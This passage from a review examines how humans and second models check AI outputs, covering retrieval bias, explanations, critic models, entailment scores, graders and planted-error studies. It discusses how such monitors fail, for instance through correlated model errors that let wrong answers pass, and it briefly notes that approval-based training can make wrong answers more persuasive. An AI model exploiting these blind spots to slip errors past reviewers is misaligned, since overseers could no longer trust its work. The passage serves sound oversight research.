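rarity = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) ÷ (n + 0.5))

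frequency = f × (k + 1) ÷ (f + k × (1 − b + b × L))

N is the number of paragraphs, n is the number that contain the word, and f is how many times the word appears in the paragraph being scored. L is that paragraph's length divided by the average length. The constants k and b are often set at about 1.2 and 0.75. With those values, in a paragraph of average length, one mention of a word counts as 1, two count as 1.38 and five as 1.77, so each further mention adds less. The paragraph's score is the sum over all the shared words.

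Suppose an interview with a tenant has 40 paragraphs, and a model claims that the tenant finds the "repairs app easy". "Repairs" appears in 20 paragraphs, "app" in 10 and "easy" in 2, so their rarities are 0.69, 1.36 and 2.80. A paragraph of average length containing "the repairs app is easy, I suppose" scores 4.85. A later paragraph, "I gave up on it in the end and my daughter does all that now," scores 0 because it shares no words with the query. A reviewer who sees the top three passages will find the first remark and have no reason to suspect that the second exists.

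Building the query from the answer adds to the problem, because the search then favours passages that resemble the claim. This does little harm when the model has invented something. No paragraph about the capercaillie mentions Alberta, so the search returns paragraphs that match other words, and a reader who can't find Alberta in them has good reason to reject the answer. That may be partly why people with passages caught so many errors. But when a one-sided reading uses the speaker's own words, the search will return the same passages the model relied on, so the 81% catch rate is unlikely to hold for such errors.

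A reviewer can reduce the bias by searching for the topic without the answer ("repairs app"), and then for words that someone who disagreed might use ("difficult", "gave up"). Search tools that compare meanings instead of words have a better chance of finding "I gave up on it", but the reviewer still sees only the top few results. Irons and colleagues cite a study by Butcher and colleagues in which people given retrieved passages worked faster than people searching the full text, but missed more of the key information.

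### From the 2023 experiment to later ones

The best-known experiment of this kind is older. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) asked 80 crowdworkers to judge the truth of 20 claims each. The claims came from a collection that people had written to fool readers, and half were true. GPT-3.5, now a very old model, received ten paragraphs from Wikipedia and explained whether each claim was true. Unlike the model in the Irons experiment, it could answer that a claim was false.

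People were right 59% of the time without help, 73% with the ten paragraphs and 74% with the explanation. They took about one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half with the paragraphs. But the explanation's verdict was wrong for 22% of the claims, and the results look different when those claims are considered separately from the rest.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
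|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

When the explanation was wrong, people did worse than chance. Overall, people who read the explanation and decided for themselves scored slightly below the 78% they would have scored by always copying its verdict. Showing arguments on both sides reduced the harm from wrong explanations, but it also removed much of the benefit of right ones, because GPT-3.5 could generate convincing arguments for falsehoods.

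Si and colleagues also asked people how they had decided. Those who rejected a wrong explanation had most often noticed that it contradicted itself, for instance by calling a claim false and then giving facts that supported it. That clue is probably rarer in newer models' explanations. Training a model on evaluators' approval can also make its wrong answers harder to spot, because the training rewards answers that convince people.

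The ten paragraphs lacked some of the evidence needed to check 18.5% of the claims, and people were less accurate on those claims.

Later experiments found similar results with other aids. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had models highlight the facts in a question and the parts of the answer that relied on them. People checked highlighted answers about 25% faster, in 47 seconds instead of 62, and were better at recognising correct ones. But when an answer was wrong, the highlights tended to make people believe it was right. A highlight shows that the model used a fact, and readers may assume it used the fact correctly.

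*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports the effects of explanations and sources, separately and together. When the model's answer was wrong, people were right only 31.8% of the time with sources alone, the best condition. They were right 23.1% of the time with both aids, 21.8% with neither and 17.2% with an explanation alone. Sources also made people spend longer on the task, especially when the answer was wrong.

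Irons and colleagues propose offering reviewers several kinds of support together. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance*, however, adding an explanation to the sources cancelled most of the sources' benefit. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, adding an explanation to the passages seemed to lower accuracy on claims the explanation got wrong, from 54% to 43%, although that difference could be due to chance. As with suggested labels, having reviewers record a judgment before seeing the explanation would be safer, though none of these experiments tested that order.

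Supporting material also helps only if people open it. Irons and colleagues discarded responses from people who hadn't looked at the supporting material and recruited replacements for those who repeatedly ignored it. Ordinary users look much less often. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026), people hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time on every system tested. On ChatGPT, where they checked the most, they clicked about 12% of the time. They still mostly rated their satisfaction with the answers above 4.

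### Verifying data for systematic reviews

Human checking has a better record in systematic reviews, which gather and compare all the research on a question. Reviewers have to copy details such as sample sizes, doses and results from each paper into a table. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025) compared two methods during six real reviews. In one, older versions of Claude filled in the table and a person verified it. In the other, people did all the work. The comparison covered 9,341 items from 63 studies, and the judges didn't know which method had produced which data.

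| | Model, then a human check | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Recall | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Precision | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The assisted method also saved a median of 41 minutes per study, though the researchers found it hard to track time consistently. Of about 148 items per study, roughly 13 were wrong or missing with the assisted method, compared with 16 when people worked without assistance. Most errors in both groups were omissions.

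An accuracy of 91% for the finished table doesn't show how many of Claude's errors the reviewers caught, because the model's first draft may have been nearly as good. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* (Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues, 2025) compared two AI tools with data that two people had extracted from 30 articles. With no human check, Elicit, a research tool built on language models, had 92% precision and recall, and ChatGPT had 91% precision and 89% recall. This is only a rough comparison, since the papers and tools differed. The standard of correctness in the study by Gartlehner and colleagues was also imperfect. Its preprint, *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, describes the standard as "enhanced human data extraction", and deciding what counted as an error took judgment.

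A 2026 trial supports the claim about time. IntuitionLabs' *Elicit AI Data Extraction Guide for Clinical Papers* (2026) describes a February preprint that compared people using Elicit with people working alone on 50 clinical trials. Those using Elicit reported finishing an average of 24.8 minutes sooner (95% confidence interval 18.8 to 30.8). On accuracy, Elicit, the company that makes the tool, cites a randomised trial, apparently the same one, in which 1.0% of 5,100 data points were hallucinations, matching the rate for experienced reviewers. That figure excludes omissions, which are more common than hallucinations. *Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?*, which covers 51,352 data points, reports median accuracy of 100% but completeness of 92%.

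Part of the time saved comes from reviewers working less independently. Cochrane, which sets standards for medical reviews, requires at least two people to extract outcome data independently. IntuitionLabs points out that a person who checks a model's table doesn't meet that requirement.

### Why fixed fields are easier to verify

With a data table, the reviewer knows what to look for. Anyone can see an empty cell under "number of participants", unlike a missing theme. The reviewer also knows roughly where to look, since papers usually give the sample size in the methods section or the first table. There is normally one right answer, so if the cell contains 142 and the paper gives 124, the reviewer doesn't have to weigh one reading against another.

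Where those conditions weaken, people and models agree less. In *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, agreement in one review was 95% on basic facts about the studies and 87% on their methods. In another review, it was 77.5% on statistical results. Human checking took 13 minutes and replaced 36 minutes of extraction. In *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers*, Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues examined 20 trials and found that Elicit often gave more detail than a person had, particularly about study design, but 95% of its entries on treatment effects matched the human data only in part. *Artificial Intelligence-Supported Evidence Synthesis*, a 2026 case study on hospital infusion pumps, also found lower agreement on complex and interpretive items.

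Not every study finds this pattern. Lagisz, Mizuno and colleagues tested Elicit on seven reviews in the life and environmental sciences, and its accuracy didn't differ by type of data. Models can also be inaccurate on fixed fields. *Human versus artificial intelligence for data extraction in systematic literature reviews*, a 2026 survey of recent studies, reports accuracies of only 37.0% to 66.7% in some regulatory and clinical trial tasks.

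Lagisz and colleagues also ran the same extractions from different accounts. The extracted values agreed 90% of the time, but the supporting quotations agreed only 46% of the time and the written reasoning 30%. Some of this disagreement is harmless, because a paper may state its sample size in three places. But two reviewers checking the same value may see different quotations, and one set may be better evidence than the other. A reviewer should save the passage they used to decide, since the tool may not show it again.

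### Claims with support in many places

All of these experiments used answers that were either right or wrong. A claim such as "tenants have lost trust in the landlord" draws on remarks across many interviews, some of which may contradict it. Long (2025), in *Hallucination vs interpretation*, compares model and human extraction for 17 questions about 187 publications and stresses the need to separate invented content from legitimate differences in interpretation. An aid that helps reviewers catch invented content may do little to help them judge interpretations.

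A few passages can show that a claim has some support, but not how much of the evidence supports or contradicts it. Suppose 12 passages discuss tenants' trust, and 9 support the claim while 3 contradict it. Three passages drawn at random would all be supportive 38% of the time (9/12 × 8/11 × 7/10), and six would be 9% of the time. A search that uses the claim's own wording will do worse than a random draw if the tenants who disagree use different words. For claims like this, a tool should retrieve every passage on the topic and let the reviewer read a random selection, or all of them if there are only 12.

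Explanations are riskier in interview analysis than they were for the articles about animals. With those articles, they did the most harm on long answers, where readers had several things to confirm. An interpretive claim may depend on dozens of interview remarks, and a model's explanation will mention a few of these and connect them into an argument. A reader can judge whether the argument is coherent, but needs the interviews to find out what it omits.

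To check a model's claim that the tenants in forty interviews "lost trust", reviewers could make a table with one row per tenant, a column for remarks that suggest trust or distrust, and a column for anything that points the other way. A model can fill it in, and a person can check each row against that tenant's transcript. If the last column is empty, the reviewer can search the transcript for a contrary remark. The table also shows whether the claim rests on 5 tenants or 30. The reviewer would still have to decide whether "lost trust" is a fair description of what those tenants said, or whether most of them were only tired of waiting for repairs.

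## Using a second model to check the first

Even with a table that has one row per tenant, a team still has forty rows to check against forty transcripts, and may want a second model to check them before a person does. The second model looks for faults, whereas the explanations in the last section mostly supported an answer. It can be a critic that checks each label against the codebook, an entailment model that estimates whether the source implies a claim, or a grader that scores a whole interpretation.

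### A critic that rereads each label

Dunivin, Noori and colleagues (2026), in *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding*, used a critic on 3,149 emails from the Apache Software Foundation, which supports open-source software. Members wrote the emails to discuss how projects had done after a probationary period. The codebook had six labels for the criteria they used, such as the quality of a project's mentors or its compliance with policy.

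In the first stage, GPT-4o decided whether each label applied to each email and wrote a brief reason. It had done well on a test set of 120 emails, with F1 between 0.74 and 1.00. A researcher then read 60 emails that had received each label, and found that 53% of the mentor labels and 47% of those for technical and market appeal were wrong. All the wrong labels came from two kinds of error. Sometimes the model ignored the label's definition, for example by applying the mentor label when the author merely mentioned being a mentor. In other cases it labeled an email that debated a criterion without using it to judge the project, such as one asking whether a licensing rule really exists.

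In the second stage, a separate call to GPT-4o, the critic, received the email, the label's definition and the first stage's reason. In the prompt, the researchers described the two errors and told the critic to reject a label only if there was no valid reason for it. They had to state that rule twice because the critic tended to reject a label as soon as it found one bad reason. They used the critic on the four labels with the most errors. The counts and precision figures below are calculated from their published rates for the 60 emails per label.

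| Label | Wrong labels caught | Correct labels rejected | Precision, before and after | Reported F1, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentor engagement | 27 of 32 | 7 of 28 | 47%, 81% | 0.55, 0.79 |
| Technical and market appeal | 21 of 28 | 2 of 32 | 53%, 81% | 0.52, 0.69 |
| Cultural alignment | 12 of 16 | 3 of 44 | 73%, 91% | 0.83, 0.88 |
| Policy compliance | 7 of 12 | 0 of 48 | 80%, 91% | 0.83, 0.87 |

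The gains in precision are large, but the critic had an advantage because the researchers tested it on the same emails they had used to identify the errors described in the prompt. The person who judged the labels had also read GPT-4o's reasons, which Dunivin and colleagues acknowledge may have anchored the judgments.

The F1 gains for the two rarest labels are probably too high. The published figures imply that recall for the mentor label rose from about 0.6 to 0.7, but a critic that only removes labels can't raise recall. Only about 6 of the 150 emails in the final test fitted the mentor label, so one or two emails could distort the estimate.

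The critic also never checked emails the first stage had left unlabelled, so it couldn't find missing labels. Dunivin and colleagues suggest reading a sample of these emails and, if many labels are missing, running a second critic that looks for reasons to add them.

Checking disagreements can also expose human mistakes. Dunivin and colleagues observe that tired coders sometimes miss a passage in a long email that plainly fits a label. Their own rules had also left unclear whether debating a criterion counted, so they tightened the rules and corrected some of the reference labels. But a team that rechecks only disagreements will miss the mistakes that people and the model share, and its corrections will tend to raise the model's score. The team should also recheck some agreements.

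### When most labels are already right

The mentor critic was useful because about half the labels were wrong. In the earlier example of 300 claims, only 15 were ungrounded. A critic with the same detection and false alarm rates would remove about 13 of those, along with 71 of the 285 sound claims, or a quarter of them. The share of ungrounded claims would fall from 5% to about 1%. The policy critic would remove about 9 ungrounded claims and perhaps no sound ones, although a test on 48 correct labels is too small to rule out a false alarm rate of 6%.

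A team should therefore find out how often the first model is wrong before letting a critic delete anything. If errors are rare, the critic should only flag claims for a person to check.

### What an entailment score measures

An entailment model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates the probability that the premise implies the hypothesis. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, used one to check 1,800 summaries of clinical trials by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The premise was the trial's record, including its results, and each sentence of the summary was a hypothesis. If a summary has m sentences with entailment probabilities e₁ to eₘ, its score is the average:

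score = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₘ) ÷ m

One annotator also rated 51 of the outputs on six aspects of faithfulness, from 1 (a clear violation) to 3. Unsupported claims were the worst problem, with an average rating of 1.55. The entailment score correlated modestly with the ratings overall (r = 0.304) but barely at all with the rating for unsupported claims (r = −0.058). With only 51 outputs, the true value of the second correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.33 to 0.22, so the score may be weakly related to unsupported claims, but not strongly enough to rely on.

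Williams explains that a sentence can be consistent with the record without originating in it. Suppose a record reports that a drug lowered blood sugar, and the summary adds that it did so by helping the kidneys remove glucose. That may be true, and nothing in the record contradicts it, but the trial didn't show it. Williams argues that such a sentence can still get a normal entailment score. A reader applying the "according to" test would reject it because the record doesn't mention kidneys.

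This explanation is incomplete. A premise doesn't imply every sentence it doesn't contradict, so a good entailment model should give the kidney sentence a low score. The model Williams used was small and gave low scores to nearly everything, with averages between 0.16 and 0.25 for the three summarisers. It may have given low scores to many sentences that the record did support. As with the ratings of discharge notes, averaging also hides single errors. Seven sentences at 0.9 and one invented sentence at 0.1 average 0.8, the same as eight sentences at 0.8. A reviewer would do better to look at the lowest-scoring sentence than at the average.

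Williams also gave the summarisers related research abstracts, which raised the average entailment score by 0.0125. The increase was statistically significant, but it can't show that the summaries contained fewer unsupported claims, because the score didn't track such claims.

### Grading whole interpretations

*How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested a model as a grader on the kind of material qualitative researchers use. Interviews with eight mathematics teachers were split into 712 excerpts, and each of five models wrote one sentence about what the speaker meant in each excerpt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, graded every sentence for faithfulness, correctness and coherence. People rated 60 of the sentences for accuracy, nuance and coherence, with three raters per sentence.

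The grader and the people agreed on which two models were worst. One of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, often produced sentences that stopped halfway, which a reader would notice without a grader. People ranked GPT-5.1 first, but the grader ranked it third. The correlation between the two overall rankings was 0.60, which could easily be chance with only five models.

The grader's coherence marks couldn't identify bad interpretations, because 59 of the 60 sentences got full marks. Its faithfulness marks varied more, but across the five models they correlated much more strongly with people's ratings of clarity (0.90) than with their ratings of accuracy (0.21). The largest disagreements were over interpretations that went beyond the literal words.

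| What the speaker said | Model's interpretation | People's rating | Grader's faithfulness mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| "oh my god, that's a lot" | The interviewer is astonished | 4.89 | 2.00 |
| "it gave me a negative, and then some support" | The system's unreliability was frustrating | 4.22 | 2.00 |
| "for math teacher. Yeah, okay" | The speaker has extensive experience as an educator | 2.22 | 5.00 |

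In the first two cases, the grader marked the interpretation down for adding something the speaker hadn't stated. In the third, it gave full marks to a sentence that was on the right topic but had little support in the speaker's words. A reviewer who trusted these marks would reject a sensible interpretation and keep one that reads too much into what the speaker said.

Some of the disagreement came from the instructions. The human raters' scoring guide rewarded attention to implied meaning, while the grader's definition of faithfulness warned against unsupported information. People may also disagree about "frustrating", just as another reader might have kept the "resignation" that Hill and colleagues dropped. Individual raters agreed only moderately, and the researchers had to average three ratings to get a reliable score. Han and colleagues recommend using a grader to eliminate weak models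 and leaving the interpretations to people.

### Planted errors

These studies compared models' checks with human judgments, which can also be wrong. Planted errors avoid much of that problem. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) planted 145 errors in 55 research manuscripts and asked two older open models, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large, to review them. Some edits made a number in the abstract contradict the results, some reversed a conclusion or trend, and others exaggerated a claim or misdescribed a figure.

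Pixtral-Large and Qwen together caught 12.1% of the errors. When they reviewed the text without the figures, Pixtral caught 67% of invalid statistical claims, such as a "significant" result with a p-value of 0.08, and Qwen caught 28%. Pixtral caught 36% of contradictory numbers and Qwen caught 1%. These were Pixtral's two best categories, so it caught a smaller share of exaggerated claims. Neither model caught any reversed trends. Telling the models to cross-check numbers and figures raised the overall rate to 22.2%. Half of the reviews written without access to the figures described figures anyway.

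Newer models catch far more errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the best system, GPT-5.5, found 71. Eleven systems together found 93. All seven that they missed were omissions, including a deleted statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. This fits Fox and colleagues' argument that a checker has trouble telling whether something is missing.

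How well a second model catches errors depends on the procedure as well as the model. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in papers from eight fields. One system read each paper a passage at a time and kept a running summary of its definitions and claims, so it could compare a conclusion with an assumption several pages earlier. It caught 68.4% of the errors in reasoning, compared with 36.8% for a single prompt about the whole paper. The same procedure could help with interview analysis, because a later remark often changes the meaning of an earlier one.

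### The price of false alarms

In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) asked six models to review statistical claims one at a time, and all six criticised every valid claim. A reviewer would learn nothing from such a model flagging a claim.

What an objection says could still help the reviewer. One false claim included a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide for a sample of 2,400, when a plausible one would be more than 50 times wider. The models pointed out that flaw in at least 95% of their reviews. A reviewer can therefore ignore general complaints about "limited evidence" and check only objections that quote a passage and give a specific reason.

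Models had the opposite problem when they reviewed claims alongside other sources. When they combined four conflicting estimates into one, impossible statistics influenced them almost as much as valid ones. Pradhan and Goley conclude that warning the models made them sceptical of valid and impossible statistics alike, but some models seem to have partly distinguished the two. On a scale where 1 means following the source completely, a checklist naming the exact flaws cut Claude Opus 4.5's reliance on impossible statistics from 0.67 to 0.28, and its reliance on valid ones from 0.68 to 0.50. Few teams could write such a checklist, because they would have to know the errors in advance.

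False alarms also take time to check. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers and found 71 planted errors. Litvak didn't check the other comments, many of which may be right because the papers had flaws of their own. At two minutes per comment, a person would need about an hour and 40 minutes to check one paper's comments. Users of the system that Nguyen and colleagues tested complained most about false positives and trivial points.

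*To Err Is Human* (2025) tests a model that checks published AI papers for mistakes. People confirmed 263 of the 316 mistakes it reported (83%), and it caught 60% of 90 planted ones. But they considered only 86 of the confirmed mistakes substantive, about a quarter of all those reported. Sorting by a model's own severity ratings may not help much to find these. In *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026), when a model and a human reviewer raised the same point but disagreed about its severity, the model rated it more severe 233 times and less severe 99 times.

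### Choosing which claims to check first

Reviewers who can check only some of the claims could start with those that depart furthest from the source's wording. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello, 2026) examined 11,943 claims for which Gemini 2.5 Pro had cited YouTube videos. Three other models judged whether each video's transcript, title or description supported the claim. The researchers also measured what share of each claim's noun phrases appeared in that text and how close the claim's meaning was to the nearest part of the transcript. Claims that scored low on either measure were more likely to be unsupported, as were longer claims.

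This helps somewhat in finding invented details, which made up a large share of the errors. But Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello warn that their analysis describes a pattern and isn't meant as a predictive tool, since the measures explain only part of the variation.

The method works less well for interpretations. Tenant 12's answer contains the word "app", so the misreading "Tenant 12 is happy with the app" would look close to the source. "The tenant has lost confidence in the repair service" is a defensible reading, but it uses none of the tenant's nouns. Sorting claims by how little their wording matches the source would put most themes near the top of the list to check, because themes are abstract, and would put misreadings that reuse the speaker's words near the bottom. A team could use the method to order claims of the same kind, as long as people also check some claims from the bottom.

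A second model's verdict depends on which model is used. The strictest judge in the audit, GPT-5.2, found two to three times as many unsupported claims as the others, mainly because it called more claims overstated. It flagged 12 claims that one human annotator considered supported. A judge may also flag a supported claim because it hasn't seen the evidence. When the researchers gave one of the judges the videos themselves for a sample of about 1,000 claims, roughly 125 that had seemed unsupported turned out to have support.

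### When both models misread the same passage

Having a model check first is most useful when there is too much for people to read. A second model can check all of the nearly 7,000 summaries that Ronaghi and colleagues produced, and people can then read the flagged ones and a random sample of the rest. However, if both models misread a passage in the same way, the second won't flag the error.

There is good evidence that models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models make more of the same mistakes when they come from the same developer or are individually more accurate. A stronger critic may therefore help less than its test scores suggest. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) adds that looking for contradictions between answers fails when the shared error is consistent.

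Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared language models with judges that choose from fixed answers without writing any reasoning. In cases where one such judge, Jev, was most confident and wrong, the language models gave the same answer 96.0% of the time, compared with about 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. Starting with Jev and passing its doubtful cases to a language model improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge. "Wrong" here means different from human ratings of things like essays and chatbot replies, so some shared errors may be differences in how strictly people and models use a rating scale.

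In Litvak's study, pooling systems raised the catch rate from 71% to 93% for errors that researchers had inserted. One correct objection from any system counted as a catch, and pooling also combines the systems' false alarms. The gain may not carry over to interpretations, because a second model checking one has to reject a reading that it might have produced itself.

Suppose a model makes 300 claims, 15 of them ungrounded, and a second model checks them. If the second model's errors were independent of the first's and it caught 80% of the ungrounded claims, it would miss 3. If it shares the first model's misreading of 9 claims and catches 80% of the other 6, it misses about 10. A person who then reads 60 of the roughly 290 unflagged claims, chosen at random, has about a 90% chance of reading at least one of those 10. If the person notices only 60% of the errors they read, the chance of noticing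 at least one is about 73%.

A reviewer who finds one error can often find more by working out what caused it and searching for others like it. Dunivin and colleagues used GPT-4o as both the labeler and the critic, so the critic probably shared many of the labeler's weaknesses. It still caught most of the wrong labels for all four criteria, probably because people had read a sample first and told it what to look for. A team should therefore audit a sample before writing the critic's instructions, then audit another from the claims the critic passes. Reviewers should judge both samples before seeing the critic's verdict.

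### People working with a critic

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a model called CriticGPT to find faults in code, using programs in which contractors had planted bugs. CriticGPT caught more of the planted bugs than experienced contractors, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program.

Some contractors started from the critic's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. Their critiques were more thorough than those of people working alone, but no more thorough than the critic's. They reported fewer imaginary or trivial problems than the critic, though still more than people working alone. They often deleted the critic's comments and less often added their own, so their main contribution was probably to remove false alarms.

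The researchers also used the critic to choose what people should recheck. It reviewed ChatGPT training answers that one person had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second person who saw the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem seriously lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second person gave a similarly poor rating 6% of the time. The difference suggests the critic found answers worth rechecking, but some people may have lowered their ratings because the critique was persuasive.

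In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) asked 66 law students to check court records from debt collection cases against seven legal requirements. For half of the reviews, students used an assistant built on GPT-4.1 that recommended an answer for each requirement and quoted passages to support it. Students were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster with the assistant.

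Five of the requirements contained defects, 89 in all. The published rates imply that students caught about 75% of the defects without the assistant and 84% with it, while false alarms fell from about 128 to 70. So the assistant helped mainly by reducing false alarms. Students corrected most of the assistant's mistakes, but accepted some that students working without it had avoided.

The assistant alone was almost as accurate as students using it, and slightly more accurate at checking whether the amount requested matched the original complaint. The students were also looking for facts that a quotation can often confirm or refute, such as a payment date or an address. Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment on interview interpretations. It would need planted misreadings and a group working without a critic. It would also need some passages that the critic misreads, to test whether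 people still notice an error when the critic has approved it.

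## What reviewers need to know

A critic model can flag a doubtful claim, but a person still has to decide whether the objection is right. Four kinds of knowledge help. One example is the claim that forty interviewed tenants "have lost trust in the landlord". A reviewer who has read all the interviews knows which tenants said the opposite. Someone who has worked in housing knows whether nine days without a boiler is unusual. Someone trained in interview research knows that forty interviews can't show how a whole city's tenants feel. Someone who knows how language models fail will check whether the model turned a few remarks into a claim about everyone. Most experienced reviewers have some of each kind of knowledge, so studies rarely separate the four.

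### Readers who already knew the book

Reading a long source takes a lot of time, so Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024, *FABLES*) hired 14 people who had already read recent books for pleasure. The researchers bought the 26 books these readers listed, nearly all of them novels. Five models, all now old, summarised each book, and GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 claims. For each claim, a reader chose "faithful", "unfaithful", "partial support" or "can't verify", gave a reason and quoted evidence where possible. Readers could search the book's text while they worked.

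In a study by Kim and colleagues, human annotators rated 91% of Claude 3 Opus's claims faithful, compared with 69% to 78% for the other models. The researchers then sorted 205 of the unfaithful claims by type.

| What the claim was about | Share of unfaithful claims | Example | Why the reader rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state of a character or relationship | 38.6% | A son is under pressure to join the family business. | His father pays bribes to get him the job he wants. |
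| An event | 31.5% | A mother confronts the woman who sold her daughter's manuscript. | The confrontation never happens. |
| A cause | 11.2% | A man becomes a suspect because the murders were meticulous. | He becomes a suspect because he was abusive. |
| The book as a whole | 11.2% | The story is non-linear. | It is mostly linear. |
| A character's inner life | 7.5% | Meeting another author fills a character with admiration. | Nothing in the book shows admiration. |

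About half of these claims took indirect reasoning to reject, while 37% contradicted something the book stated directly. No single passage can show that a confrontation never happens or that a story is mostly linear. One reader could tell "right away" whether a claim about a theme was true but had trouble finding a quotation to prove it. Another thought that accurately citing evidence for a claim about writing style would mean citing the whole book.

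The researchers also tested whether the readers' quotations were enough for a judge who hadn't read the book. They gave GPT-4 Turbo the quotations along with claims about seven of the books. It identified unfaithful claims with an F1 of 0.26, compared with about 0.17 for calling every claim unfaithful. Given the whole book, it scored 0.39 and Claude 3 Opus scored 0.58. Current models would probably do better with either the quotations or the whole book, but the gap between the two suggests that the readers used knowledge their quotations didn't contain.

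Familiarity also helped the readers notice omissions. They complained of missing information in 52% of Claude 3 Opus's summaries and in 65% to 85% of the other models'. In the Southampton study, the reviewer who already knew the interviews had the same advantage.

Kim and colleagues studied only people who had read the books, so they couldn't measure how much familiarity helps reviewers catch errors. The readers' own judgments served as the standard of correctness. For two books, a second reader checked 115 of the same claims and agreed with the first on 91.3%, with a kappa of 0.62. If we count each label simply as faithful or not, those figures would be consistent with each reader flagging about 15 claims as unfaithful, with only 10 flagged by both. So even people who know a book well may disagree about many of the errors in claims about it.

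The work was slow, too. Readers took about 11 hours to check five summaries, or more than five minutes per claim.

### Authors checking answers about their own papers

Authors know their own papers even better than those readers knew the novels. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten scientists and engineers recruited through NASA's Langley Research Center each wrote 12 questions about three of their own papers, and a small open model, now old, answered the questions. The experts first criticised the answers freely, then reviewed them again with a checklist of known errors.

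Without the checklist, all ten experts found places where the model had misinterpreted a paper, and eight noticed that it had missed a main point. But only one noticed invented citation details, such as a wrong author or page number. With the checklist, eight found such details according to the study's table, although the text names only five.

An author remembers what a paper argues but has little reason to remember its page numbers. A program or an assistant can check those, so authors can spend their time on the interpretations. The study had no group that read the answers twice without a checklist, so the experts might have found some of the citation errors just by rereading.

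Some answers were accurate but didn't address the question. When one expert asked how diffractive optics are made, the model described their properties instead. "None of it's wrong," the expert said, "but it's not the question that was asked." Another expert worried that people who hadn't read a paper closely wouldn't know when the model had ignored an important section.

### The same wrong answers, with and without expertise

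At an earlier stage of the NASA project, two experts and a model developer commented on the same 68 answers. Their comments contained 49 kinds of criticism. Both the experts and the developer raised 20 of these, only the experts raised 15, and only the developer raised 14. One answer described how engineers had tested a set of microphones before using them. The developer noted that the answer lacked detail, while one expert recognised that it left out the main test, from which the team had learned most about improving the equipment.

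Another answer expanded "BVI noise" as "Boundary Value Problem", when it means "Blade Vortex Interaction", a sound that helicopter rotors make. The model then built a consistent but wrong explanation on that. A reader outside the field would probably have accepted it. Even the doctors reviewing discharge documents, who presumably knew the abbreviations, corrected only 27% of the wrong expansions.

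These experts had also written the papers, so their comments reflect familiarity with the work as well as subject knowledge. Medical experiments come closer to isolating the effect of training. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written reports of 15 fictional breast imaging cases. Each report included an AI estimate of the cancer risk, which was deliberately wrong in half of the evaluations. Ten residents had completed a breast radiology rotation, and ten were earlier in their training.

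*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists real mammograms with suggested ratings. The radiologists believed the ratings came from a new AI product.

| Group | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage residents | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
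| Moderately experienced radiologists | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The residents' figures measure how accurately they chose what to do next, such as a biopsy, and the radiologists' figures measure how accurately they rated the image. In both experiments, the people with more training resisted wrong advice better. But the advanced residents lost hardly any accuracy, while the very experienced radiologists lost almost half of theirs.

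The studies' designs may explain the difference. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The residents saw wrong estimates much more often, and each was at least 33 percentage points from the right one. The advanced residents gave these estimates a median confidence of 1 out of 5, so they had noticed the problem, while the early-stage residents gave them 3. Expertise probably protects reviewers less when a tool is usually right and its errors are plausible, which are the conditions under which reviewers encounter most errors in a good model's work.

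The early-stage residents put only 57.3% of cases in the right diagnostic group even when the AI was correct. Telling them to distrust the AI wouldn't have given them the knowledge to find the right answer themselves.

### What an evaluator and four models each missed

Experts miss errors even when no model influences them. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* compared people and models on 24 papers about whether a virus similar to one found in mice causes breast cancer. A trainee clinician-scientist looked for contradictions within each paper and discussed them with the team, while four models released in 2025 did the same search separately.

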